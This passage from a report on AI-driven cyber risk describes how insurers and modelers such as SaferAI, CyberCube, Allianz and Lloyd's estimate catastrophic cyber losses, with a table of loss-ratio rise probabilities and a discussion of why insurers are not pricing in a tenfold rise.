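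Researchers could instead ask experts directly how much total losses would change. The experts could then account for how defenders would respond and whether high profits would attract more criminals. But it would be harder to tell why two experts disagreed, while SaferAI's method can show whether they differ over the number of attackers or the damage each one does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, identifies only a few publications as the foundation of this field, so nobody can yet check SaferAI's results against a range of similar models.

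### What insurers allow for

Insurers have to estimate how much they could lose in a bad year, because they can go bankrupt if they get it badly wrong. They use past claims to estimate unrelated losses at individual companies. For events that hit many customers at once, they use a separate catastrophe model, according to the Cyber Industry Steering Group, an insurance industry body.

Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, CyberCube published its existing assumptions about how likely an insurer's losses are to exceed what the insurer planned for. It measures losses by the loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums. The last column applies each rise to a hypothetical insurer that had planned for a loss ratio of 50%.

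| Rise in the loss ratio | Chance | Losses compared with plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25% | 1.2 times |
| 20 points | 10% | 1.4 times |
| 30 points | A few per cent at most | 1.6 times |

A tenfold rise would take this insurer's ratio to 500%, or 450 points above plan. CyberCube's example of a bad year is 2019, when it says ransomware and a serious Windows flaw contributed to an average rise of 30 points across the American industry. But CyberCube was making assumptions about how much any year might vary, not estimating how much Mythos adds. Its catastrophe model also has a setting for periods when attacks are easier or attackers less restrained, and the company thought both might now be true.

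The Casualty Actuarial Society reports that insured losses rose at least eightfold over several years, from $500 million in 2019 to at least $4 billion. Insurers also sold many more policies in that time, so the risk to each customer rose much less. The insurer Coalition expects AI to raise claims in the near future by making email and payment fraud more frequent (Underhill, 2026). More fraud would add to ordinary losses, but this forecast is weak evidence about catastrophes.

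Some of the worst events would never appear in insurers' figures. Since 2023 the Lloyd's insurance market in London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. If such an attack shut down a power grid, the government and companies without cover would bear much of the loss.

Insurers also know little about how much AI has contributed to losses so far. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in a survey by the insurer Allianz, but that AI isn't among the top 20 causes in claims data. The survey measures worry about AI in general, including lawsuits and mistakes. Allianz thinks the confirmed losses are the "tip of the iceberg", because most insurers aren't set up to record AI's part in a claim.

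Insurers don't seem to expect losses to rise tenfold next year. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* reports that cyber insurance rates are still falling even as losses become more frequent, and that some insurers are extending their cover for failures at customers' suppliers. But competition holds prices down, and because most cyber policies last a year, insurers can charge more after a bad year and have little reason to charge now for a catastrophe that may be ten years away.
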